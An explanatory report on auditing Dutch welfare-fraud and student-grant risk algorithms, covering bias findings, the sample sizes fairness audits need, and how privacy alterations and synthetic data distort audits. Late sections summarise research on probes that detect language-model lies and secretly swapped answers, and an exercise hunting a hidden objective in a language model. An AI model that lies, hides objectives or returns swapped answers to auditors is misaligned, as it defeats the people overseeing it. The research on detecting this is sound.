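The copies can also separate the effect of a characteristic from the effects of others that often accompany it. Parents in the real data were almost 1.7 times as common in the top tenth as in the data as a whole. When the journalists turned everyone into a parent of one child, the figure was only 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from other characteristics more common among parents, such as having been in a relationship. One weakness of the method is that it creates some people who hardly exist, such as pensioners with toddlers. Lighthouse repeated the tests on synthetic data and mostly got similar results.

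The training data did not represent the people the city used the model on. About half the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample of Rotterdam's recipients. Only 52 were under 27, whereas a representative dataset of that size would have included about 880. Yet the model relied on age more than on anything else and gave young people the highest scores.

Past investigations are also a poor guide to who cheats. The city had chosen some people at random, some after anonymous tips and some because they belonged to a group it was checking, such as young men in one neighbourhood. A model trained on such files can learn whom officials suspected. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes an example from the 1980s, when a British medical school trained a program on its old admission decisions. The program discriminated against women and people from immigrant families, as the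 staff apparently had.

In Rotterdam's files, the label "yes fraud" covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating. A system that predicts who will fill in a form wrongly will flag people who struggle with Dutch, and officials who read its output as a fraud score will suspect those people of dishonesty.

The model wasn't very good at finding rule-breakers either. The city's own evaluation found it 50% better than choosing people at random. If random checks find a problem in 21% of cases, checks on people the model selected would find one in about 32%, and about 680 of every 1,000 people selected would have done nothing wrong.

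The journalists could not work out whether the system wrongly selected more women than men, because they never received the outcomes of the investigations, which Rotterdam had. A higher score for women is not in itself an error if women break the rules more often. The missing outcomes were the largest gap in an otherwise unusually complete release.

Rotterdam paused the model in 2021, after government-backed auditors found that some of the data could lead to biased results and that citizens couldn't tell whether the model had flagged them, as the Rainforest Journalism Fund reports. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), first published by MIT Technology Review, credits the 2023 investigation with forcing the suspension, which doesn't fit that timeline. Rotterdam says its own checks had also found bias, and that it changed the variables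 four times before giving up. The city accepted the journalists' main findings but refused to share details of the replacement it was building.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam was far more open, sending its code and documents as soon as Lighthouse asked for them in early 2023. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, officials were confident at the time that they had built a fair system. Other governments may likewise volunteer material mainly when they expect it to look good.

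The city wanted the model to spread wrongful investigations evenly. It chose to measure this by the false positive share:

false positive share = wrongly flagged people in a group ÷ all people in the group

This share differs from the false positive rate, which divides by the honest people only. An agency can calculate the share by checking only the people it flagged, but the share can make a disparity look smaller. For the original model, it was 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for Dutch ones, a ratio of 1.3. The ratio of their false positive rates was 1.7. The gap in shares was smaller because proportionally fewer non-Dutch applicants were honest and could be wrongly flagged. The published figures imply that about 40% of the non-Dutch applications in the test needed no investigation, compared with 53% of the Dutch ones.

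Officials tried to remove the disparity by changing how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose files had warranted investigation, and more to those whose files had been fine. They did the opposite for Western applicants. In testing, the gap in wrongful flags between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants nearly disappeared. But Lighthouse Reports found that the change made things worse for full-time parents, an effect the city had not checked for. The model had already wrongly flagged these parents more often than others.

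The city then ran a live pilot in mid-2023 with nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than the city had hoped and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias had also switched direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men.

The reversal is hard to explain. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice, so the cut-off score was probably too low for real applicants. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but it might not have removed the new bias. Some of the gap between women and men may have been due to chance. Suppose each sex submitted 800 applications and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. Even if the model treated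 the sexes alike, a gap that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

In November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. In March 2022 the city's advisory council of benefit recipients and their advocates had urged it to stop, arguing that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

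Amsterdam then went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate. The city's analysis had found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, much as the model did in the pilot. The city has promised a report on bias in the human process but has postponed it several times. Stopping a biased model protects people only if its replacement is fairer, and Amsterdam has not yet shown that its caseworkers are fairer than the model.

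The public register gives a much more favorable account than the journalists do. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official entry for Smart Check, was last edited in September 2025, almost two years after the city ended the pilot. It marks the model as out of use but still says that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff. The entry contains no pilot results. A citizen who relied on it would believe that the city had dropped a model that worked.

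A weakness of the journalists' figures is that the city calculated them. Lighthouse saw no sign of manipulation, and the results largely matched internal reports, but the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier analysis, including which cases it had used for training and which for testing. An agency that wants others to check its work should save the files needed to reproduce it when it does the analysis.

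### The Dutch student-grant checks

Dutch students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant, and some claim it while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023 the Education Executive Agency, known as DUO, gave each recipient a risk score between 0 and 180. The score depended on three factors and was higher for students in vocational education, younger students and those who lived near their parents. DUO did not use machine learning, and the formula did not include ethnicity.

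DUO had shared only the general scope of its system, not how it worked, according to *SP calls for DUO checks to be paused* in the university magazine Cursor. DUO said that students' origin played no role because the algorithm didn't use it. In June 2023 a group of Dutch newsrooms reported that more than 95% of the students appealing against DUO's decisions had a migration background. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, suspended the algorithm and ordered random checks instead, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Dijkgraaf acts to temporarily disable DUO algorithm*.

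DUO did not record where students or their parents came from, so the investigators whom the government then appointed, like everyone else, had to rely on surnames and estimates until the spring of 2024. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) describes how this changed. DUO sent the national statistics office lists of the students at each stage of the checks, with their citizen numbers. The office linked these to its own records of origin and returned only totals, rounded to the nearest ten and leaving out groups smaller than ten, so that nobody at DUO learned any student's background.

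Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) analysed the totals for more than 300,000 students. DUO had commissioned the work from Algorithm Audit, a non-profit. The main results, for 2014, compare students with a non-European migration background with students of Dutch origin:

| Stage | Times as likely as students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| High-risk score | 2.0 |
| Staff chose the student for a home visit | 6.2 |
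| Home visit that found no misuse | 3.0 |

If staff had picked high-risk students at random, the gap would have stayed at about 2.0. Their choices roughly tripled it, so an audit of the score alone would have missed most of the problem. Among students with a high-risk score, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be chosen for a check.

The investigators found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. Staff followed instructions, some of which may have had unequal effects. For example, staff did not visit student residences, and they looked for students registered with relatives or in homes that were small for the number of residents. The audit did not establish which instructions caused the gap, which would require examining each one separately.

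DUO caught many students with a non-European background, but this does not by itself justify the checks, because an agency finds more misuse in a group it checks more. Suppose that one student in 20 cheats in both groups, and inspectors visit 620 students in one group and 100 in the other. They will catch about 31 students in the first group and 5 in the second. Algorithm Audit concluded that heavy checking largely explained why DUO caught so many of these students. It could not say whether the true rates of misuse differed, because DUO's random samples were too small.

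A later paper, *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025), examines whether an auditor could have spotted the bias without any data on origin. The tool repeatedly splits students into clusters with similar characteristics, looking for clusters that the algorithm treats differently. It then tests the differences on students it has set aside, to guard against flukes. It produced three clusters from the 2014 data. In the worst-treated cluster, half of the students had a high-risk score, compared with 3% and 19% in the others. An estimated 41% of the students in that cluster had a non-European background, compared with 10% and 17% in the others.

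The software was almost certain to find a high-scoring cluster, because it grouped students by the same three characteristics that DUO used to calculate the score. To learn that the cluster contained many students from migrant families, an auditor would need the statistics office's totals or knowledge of who tends to enrol in Dutch vocational education. The tool is still useful for deciding where to look. The paper measures only who received a high score, because DUO knew the true living situation of just 3,179 of the 298,882 students studied.

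This case had larger consequences than any of the others. The government apologised in 2024. In October of that year a court ruled that evidence from the discriminatory checks was invalid, and in November the education minister announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students, according to Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education*. The same page includes the statistics office's totals and the code, so anyone can repeat the analysis. The Dutch data protection authority separately found that DUO had broken privacy law by distinguishing between students without an objective justification. DUO checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022, according to DataGuidance, a legal news service.

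### What changed afterwards

These cases can't show how often a release leads to a correction, because they are well known for the fault somebody found and the response from an authority or company. Agencies that publish their data and hear nothing, or that refuse every request, get little coverage. The French family allowance fund told Lighthouse that it had never audited its fraud model for bias.

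Stopping one system has not necessarily changed how a government builds others. In its annual report for 2023, the Dutch data protection authority said that "very little has changed" since a parliamentary inquiry into the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax office wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud (Dutch News, *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*, 2024). Outsiders still have to ask for basic documents. For one report, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) had to file records requests with ten municipalities to get the risk assessments and bias analyses of their algorithms.

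In 2026 a Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism advised the government to give up data-driven profiling altogether and instead check people at random or check everyone, according to Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026). Random checks are easier to explain, and they produce the representative outcome data that auditors lacked in Rotterdam and at DUO. But they catch fewer rule-breakers per visit. Based on Rotterdam's figures, 1,000 random checks would find about 210 problems, while 1,000 checks selected by the model would find about 315. A city might reasonably accept that loss to avoid singling people out, but giving up a more accurate model would mean missing more problems.

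If the government does use profiling, the commission wants it to first prove that the method is necessary and proportionate, and to test it for discriminatory effects. DUO is already building a new system to detect misuse of the grant, and education minister Rianne Letschert has promised an independent check before it starts.

A check before launch is worthwhile but may not be enough. The researcher Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* in April 2026, said people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. Amsterdam's experience supports her, since Smart Check passed the city's bias test and then failed in use. DUO could keep checking after launch by sending the statistics office its lists every year, including the students staff pick by hand, and publishing the totals.

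## How much data and access an accurate audit needs

Some of the Dutch audits were inconclusive because they covered too few people. DUO's random checks were too small to establish whether students from different backgrounds misused the grant at different rates, and chance may explain some of the gap between women and men in Amsterdam's pilot. More records would help, but records about benefit claimants are sensitive, and agencies often want to remove or alter some of the data before sharing it, which can make an audit's results wrong.

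### How many people an audit must cover

The benefits agency's model wrongly flags 15% of honest claimants in group A and 10% in group B. An outsider has to estimate these rates from a sample, so an audit can report a false gap or miss a real one. The significance level is the chance of reporting a gap when the model treats the groups alike, and researchers usually set it at 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a gap of a given size when it exists, and the usual target is 80%.

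*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a formula for the number of people this takes. For false positive rates of a and b, it is

honest claimants in each group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (a − b)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 15% and 10%, the answer is 2.8² × (0.1275 + 0.09) ÷ 0.05², or about 680. A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* gives 686. Smaller audits usually miss the gap:

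| Honest claimants in each group | Chance of detecting the gap | Margin of error around the measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19% | ±9.1 points |
| 200 | 33% | ±6.5 points |
| 400 | 57% | ±4.6 points |
| 680 | 80% | ±3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 92% | ±2.9 points |

An audit of 100 people in each group can only report gaps of about nine points or more, since smaller ones could easily be due to chance. If it does detect the five-point gap, it will therefore make the gap look almost twice as large as it is.

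The number of honest claimants required rises steeply as the gap shrinks. Detecting a difference between 15% and 12.5% would take about 3,000 in each group.

Nobody knows in advance which claimants are honest. In the example, five in six claimants are honest, so the agency would have to investigate a random sample of about 820 people in each group to find 680 honest ones. Even publishing all of the fraud model's code would not reduce that number.

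### Why small minorities are hardest to audit

Suppose group A is a small minority, and the agency has good records on as many people in group B as it needs. The rate for group B is then almost exact, and the remaining uncertainty comes from group A. Removing b(1 − b) from the brackets in the formula gives a required sample of about 400 honest claimants from group A. If they make up 2% of all honest claimants, a simple random sample would need about 20,000 honest people to include 400 of them. The agency could instead sample group A more heavily, but it can't reach 400 in a town where only 150 such people claim benefits.

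Combining characteristics makes the groups even smaller. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated how large a group must be for a test to detect bias against it. If a system rejects 90% of people overall, a standard test cannot find a statistically significant difference for a group of fewer than 35, even if the system rejects every member.

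Some auditors skip the calculation and call any gap above a fixed size unfair. When Ferrara and colleagues applied a ten-point limit to the COMPAS reoffending data, one small group counted as unfairly treated in roughly half of 20 random splits of the records, so the verdict depended on the split. In a set of US census records, the gap for a large group fell below the same limit and was not counted as unfair, although it was too consistent to be due to chance.

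Some errors affect only a few people, which makes them even harder to measure. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes a method for auditing clinical risk models, estimates that detecting a five-point gap with 80% power requires roughly 8,000 patients in each group. No subgroup in its benchmark is that large. The required number is probably so high partly because the fairness measure depends on how many patients with a condition the model identifies, and most patients don't have the condition.

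Auditors who check many small groups also find differences that are due to chance. The COMPAS data has six labels for race, three age bands and two sexes, which make 36 combinations. At a 5% significance level, testing all 36 would produce about two false alarms on average even if the tool were fair, and reporting only those results would mislead readers.

### What altering the data does to an audit

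Zaccour and colleagues measured the damage by simulating audits in which they knew what a good audit would find. They trained one model on the records of 25,835 people on parole in Georgia to predict who would reoffend within three years. They trained another on the records of 221,702 low-income New Yorkers to predict who had public health insurance. For each model, they set aside 30% of the records to measure how differently it treated racial groups.

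Both models showed fairly small disparities. To test audits on a large disparity too, the researchers made a second version of each dataset in which they moved 95% of the people with a positive prediction into the disadvantaged group. For each of the four resulting cases, they audited the complete data and calculated a 95% interval for the disparity. Then they degraded the data, repeated the audit many times and counted how often the new estimate fell inside the original interval.

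An auditor who received only totals did well. Differential privacy protected these totals by adding calibrated random errors to hide individuals. When the totals covered all the audit records and ε was 0.5 (an average error of about two people per count), every estimate fell inside the interval. When ε was 0.05, which gives much stricter privacy protection, between 63% and 99% of estimates did.

Totals from a small sample were less accurate. With 1,000 records, an ε of 1 and a large disparity, 52% of estimates fell inside the interval for the reoffending model and 20% for the insurance model. Most of the loss of accuracy came from the small sample, because 1,000 records would produce about the same percentages with no added errors. The published figures for small disparities are identical at 1,000 and 5,000 records, which looks like a copying mistake.

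For auditors with record-level data, much depended on whether they also had the model's outputs. Those without outputs had to use 70% of their records to rebuild the model and could audit the copy only on the remaining 30%. The table shows the share of estimates inside the original interval, from the worst of the four cases to the best:

| What happened to the records | With the model's outputs | Without them |
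|---|---|---|
| Auditor received 30% of them | 64% to 72% | 65% to 70% |
| Auditor received 3% of them | 18% to 24% | 19% to 26% |
| Least important column removed | 12% to 93% | Under 1% to 66% |
| 1% of key values missing, disadvantaged group only | 49% to 95% | Under 1% to 65% |
| 5% of key values missing, disadvantaged group only | Under 1% to 73% | Under 1% to 71% |
| Synthetic records instead of real ones | 7% or less | 8% or less |

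An auditor can still identify the right group from an estimate that falls outside the interval, so these percentages are not the rate of wrong conclusions.

Data minimisation means sharing no more data than a task requires, for example by sharing fewer people's records. Sharing fewer records made the audit results less precise but did not push them in a particular direction. With 30% of the records, chance alone would put about 72% of estimates inside the interval, close to what the researchers found. In one case, the model was seven percentage points more likely to label Black people as future reoffenders, but more than 10% of the audits with 1,000 records, and 25% of those with 500, suggested that it disadvantaged white people instead.

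Agencies also minimise data by deleting columns. This doesn't distort a comparison of groups if the file includes the model's original decisions, but it can if the auditor has to run the incomplete records through the model to get its outputs. When Zaccour and colleagues removed columns, starting with the least important, the results became unreliable after five to seven removals for the reoffending model, but after only two or three for the insurance model. Large disparities looked smaller than they were. An auditor who doesn't know the model's full list of inputs may not notice that some are missing.

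**Gaps in one group's records.** Records on disadvantaged people are often less complete than records on other people. When the researchers deleted values only from the disadvantaged group's records, fair models looked biased and very biased models looked somewhat fairer. An auditor can at least see such gaps and report them.

Synthetic data was by far the worst option. It consists of records of invented people whose characteristics follow roughly the same patterns as those of real people. One of the four generators, PrivBayes, made every model look fair, whatever the real disparity was. The other three partly distinguished small disparities from large ones but understated both. This should worry agencies, because the consultancy Deloitte and the non-profit Algorithm Audit both present synthetic data as a way to audit.

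The simulations probably exaggerate some of these effects. In the two cases with a large disparity, the researchers assigned people to groups according to the original model's predictions. Anything that changes a prediction, such as a missing column or a rebuilt model, therefore weakens the link between prediction and group and makes the disparity look smaller. With real discrimination, the measured disparity would not always shrink so quickly. The result for synthetic data was almost as bad in the two cases with ordinary groups, so it does not depend on this way of assigning groups.

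Synthetic data worked reasonably well for the journalists' tests of Rotterdam's fraud model. The tests changed one characteristic at a time, which requires plausible inputs but not data that accurately reproduces how often each kind of person gets flagged.

### When totals serve better than records

Removing names and addresses doesn't affect a comparison of error rates, but it often leaves people identifiable. The agency then has to alter the records further, and accurate totals become more useful than the altered records. If the benefits agency publishes its four totals with an average error of two people, the false positive rate for group A will still be very close to 15%. A synthetic file with 2,400 rows would appear to offer much more data, but it might show no gap between the groups' error rates.

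Totals are less reliable for very small groups, where the random errors matter more, and they cover only the groups the agency chose to count. An outsider with four totals can't find out whether single mothers fare worse than other women, or whether the gap comes from one region. Zaccour and colleagues think agencies should publish such totals by default, after consulting researchers about which groups to compare, and still give auditors privileged access to real records. They also warn that an organisation could release poor data and claim credit for openness while hiding a disparity.

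European data protection law is less of an obstacle than agencies sometimes suggest. It limits data to what is necessary for a purpose, but it also requires the data to be adequate for that purpose, and a file too damaged to use in an audit does not meet that requirement.

An agency willing to share its model but no records can also train the model with differential privacy, which protects the people in the training data. In the simulations, this lowered the accuracy of one type of reoffending model from 67% to between 62% and 64%. Auditors could examine such models about as reliably as others, as long as they had a large sample with every column.

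### How far one resource can replace another

Zaccour and colleagues varied the data and gave their auditors no view of the model's internal calculations. Goyal and colleagues varied internal access, data and computing power together. They treated an audit as a prediction task and replaced the auditor with a small neural network, which they called a probe. The probe received information about a system and learned to estimate something the auditor would want to know. The researchers already knew the right answer, so they could score the estimate.

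They then repeat this with different amounts of access, data and computing power. Access ranges from seeing only the system's final answer to seeing the internal calculations behind it. Data is the number of questions the auditor can ask, and computing power is the size of the probe. Combinations that score equally well form a line, like points of equal height on a map. If one line connects an audit with much access and little data to one with little access and much data, an auditor can substitute access for data or data for access.

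The probe was tested on three tasks. In the first, it estimated how far apart a model's average predictions were for two groups. In the second, it had to detect answers that a developer had secretly swapped, and in the third, lies told by language models. The score for the last two tasks is the chance that the probe rates a dishonest answer as more suspicious than an honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

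| Task | Effect of more data | Effect of more access | Effect of more computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a gap between groups | Error falls by 4 to 10 points with larger probes | Error falls by 1 to 3 points | Error falls by 2 to 10 points |
| Spotting swapped answers | Helps up to about 100 questions per model | Score rises by about 0.19 | Little, except for the smallest probes |
| Spotting lies | Score rises by 0.17 without internal access, 0.06 with it | Score rises by 0.13 with one internal layer, then hardly at all | Score rises by at most 0.035 |

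An auditor who wants to compare how often a fraud model flags men and women should negotiate for more records before asking for the code. The auditor can measure the gap from the model's outputs, so looking inside the model adds little.

More data cannot make up for limited access if a developer swaps answers, returning the model's answer about one claimant when asked about another. A probe that saw only the final yes or no did no better than guessing, regardless of its size or how many questions it asked.

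Lie detection fell in between. A probe with 100 examples and one layer of the model's internal calculations scored 0.92, slightly more than a probe with 3,000 examples and no internal layer (0.90). A probe with 3,000 examples and one layer scored 0.98. But the probes had mostly learned to recognise one kind of lie. Even with the most data and access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on new kinds of lie, and more data or access sometimes lowered the score on these.

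These exchange rates are rough guides. The models in the first two tasks were tiny, with five inputs each, and the charts show the best of 64 runs for each combination, whereas a real auditor gets only one run. The researchers also trained the probes that estimated gaps on more than 1,000 other models with known gaps, and nobody has a collection like that for welfare fraud models. But a skilled auditor might find a better method than any the researchers tried, so the scores are closer to a minimum than a maximum.

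Choosing questions carefully can also reduce the amount of data an audit needs. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes software that picks the most informative questions to ask a language model. In tests on hate speech detection and on guessing people's professions, it needed about a tenth as many questions as random selection to measure a gap between groups. Its developers say it isn't yet a finished tool that independent auditors can use. It would also be of limited help with the benefits agency, because auditors can learn how a model treats a claim by questioning it, but not whether the claim was honest.

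### What black-box access cannot establish

An auditor can find many of a model's flaws just by querying it. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) hid one flaw, such as reversing the effect of a known risk factor, in each of 24 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. They mixed these with eight unaltered models and had GPT-6 Astra audit all 32 through queries alone. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Loading the weights of two of the unaltered models barely improved its descriptions of them.

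It also reported many other problems. Of 1,089 reports the researchers could check, 60% failed a test they had set in advance. Most of the failures described something that was present but small, and 15% of all checked reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. The instructions had named the kinds of problem to look for, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would find unexpected ones.

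The unaltered models contained 601 relationships that doctors would not expect. Only 11% of these held up in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. Even an auditor who describes a model accurately needs records of real outcomes to know whether the model is right about people.

Even unlimited questions would not guarantee an accurate audit. An auditor with black-box access has to trust that the answers come from the system in use, and Goyal and colleagues' experiment with swapped answers shows how hard it is to catch a developer who cheats. They also cite an exercise in which teams searched a language model for an objective that its makers had hidden. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, but a team that could only ask questions did not.

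Tests can also miss rare faults. If 1,000 random test claims produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would affect 300 people a year in a system that handles 100,000 claims. Testing only the model can also miss problems elsewhere in the process. At DUO, most of the disparity arose when staff chose whom to visit, which nobody could have discovered by querying the formula.

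### A privacy breach or a false all-clear

Publishing records can expose people who have done nothing wrong, and the agency can't take the file back.

Releasing too little data also harms people, though the harm is harder to see. If the agency deals with 20,000 honest claimants from group A each year, the five-point gap puts an additional 1,000 people under wrongful suspicion. If a weak audit clears the model, the agency will probably keep using it, and campaigners will find it harder to get the second audit needed to correct the mistake.

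Members of a small minority are often the easiest people to identify in a dataset and the ones whose mistreatment an audit is most likely to miss. Random errors added to protect their privacy distort their group's figures the most. Even if every record were published, there might be too few from the group for an accurate audit.

An agency can combine several years of results if the model has not changed much. A group with 80 honest claimants a year reaches 400 after five years. Cities that use the same software could also combine their totals. When totals are not enough to answer a question, approved examiners could work on unaltered records in a secure facility. This is a better compromise than releasing a public file so altered that the bias can no longer be detected.

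Synthetic records are useful for writing and testing audit code. But an audit that uses them to judge whether a system is fair could miss unfairness, and the records may still reveal something about real people. Some agencies will be tempted to publish them because they seem to avoid both dangers.

### What a release should state

Outsiders can judge what a dataset is good for only if the agency describes it properly. With the data, it should publish

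- the number of people behind each rate, group by group;
- the margin of error, and the smallest gap that the data could reliably reveal;
- how it decided who was honest, and how it chose whom to investigate;
- the version of the model, the cut-off score and the period, and whether the outputs are the original decisions or come from a later run;
- every alteration, including deleted columns, values missing in each group, the ε and any synthetic records; and
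- all the groups and measures it examined, including those that showed nothing.

The number of people matters because a large file can contain very few relevant cases. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) describes a comparison of how well a model predicted hospital readmissions for patients of different races. The rates for two of the groups were based on 43 and 31 readmissions.

The paper also shows why a pass or fail alone is not enough. It tested the same models with different settings for the computer's arithmetic and checked whether gaps stayed within a five-point limit. The verdict changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the margin of error included the limit, and in none of the 43 where it did not.

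For two groups of equal size, KAISEN's formula for the smallest detectable gap comes to

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the typical rate and n the number of relevant people in each group. At a typical rate of 12.5%, this is about 4 points with 1,000 honest claimants in each group and 13 points with 100.

With 1,000 honest claimants in each group, the benefits agency could therefore report that its model wrongly flags people in group A more often than in group B, by between two and eight percentage points. If a third group had only 60 honest claimants, the model would have to wrongly flag about 26% of them before a comparison with group B would reliably detect the difference. As *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) points out, the uncertainty in very small groups can exceed the disparity that an audit is trying to measure. If the comparison finds no difference, the agency should list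 the third group as unresolved rather than cleared.
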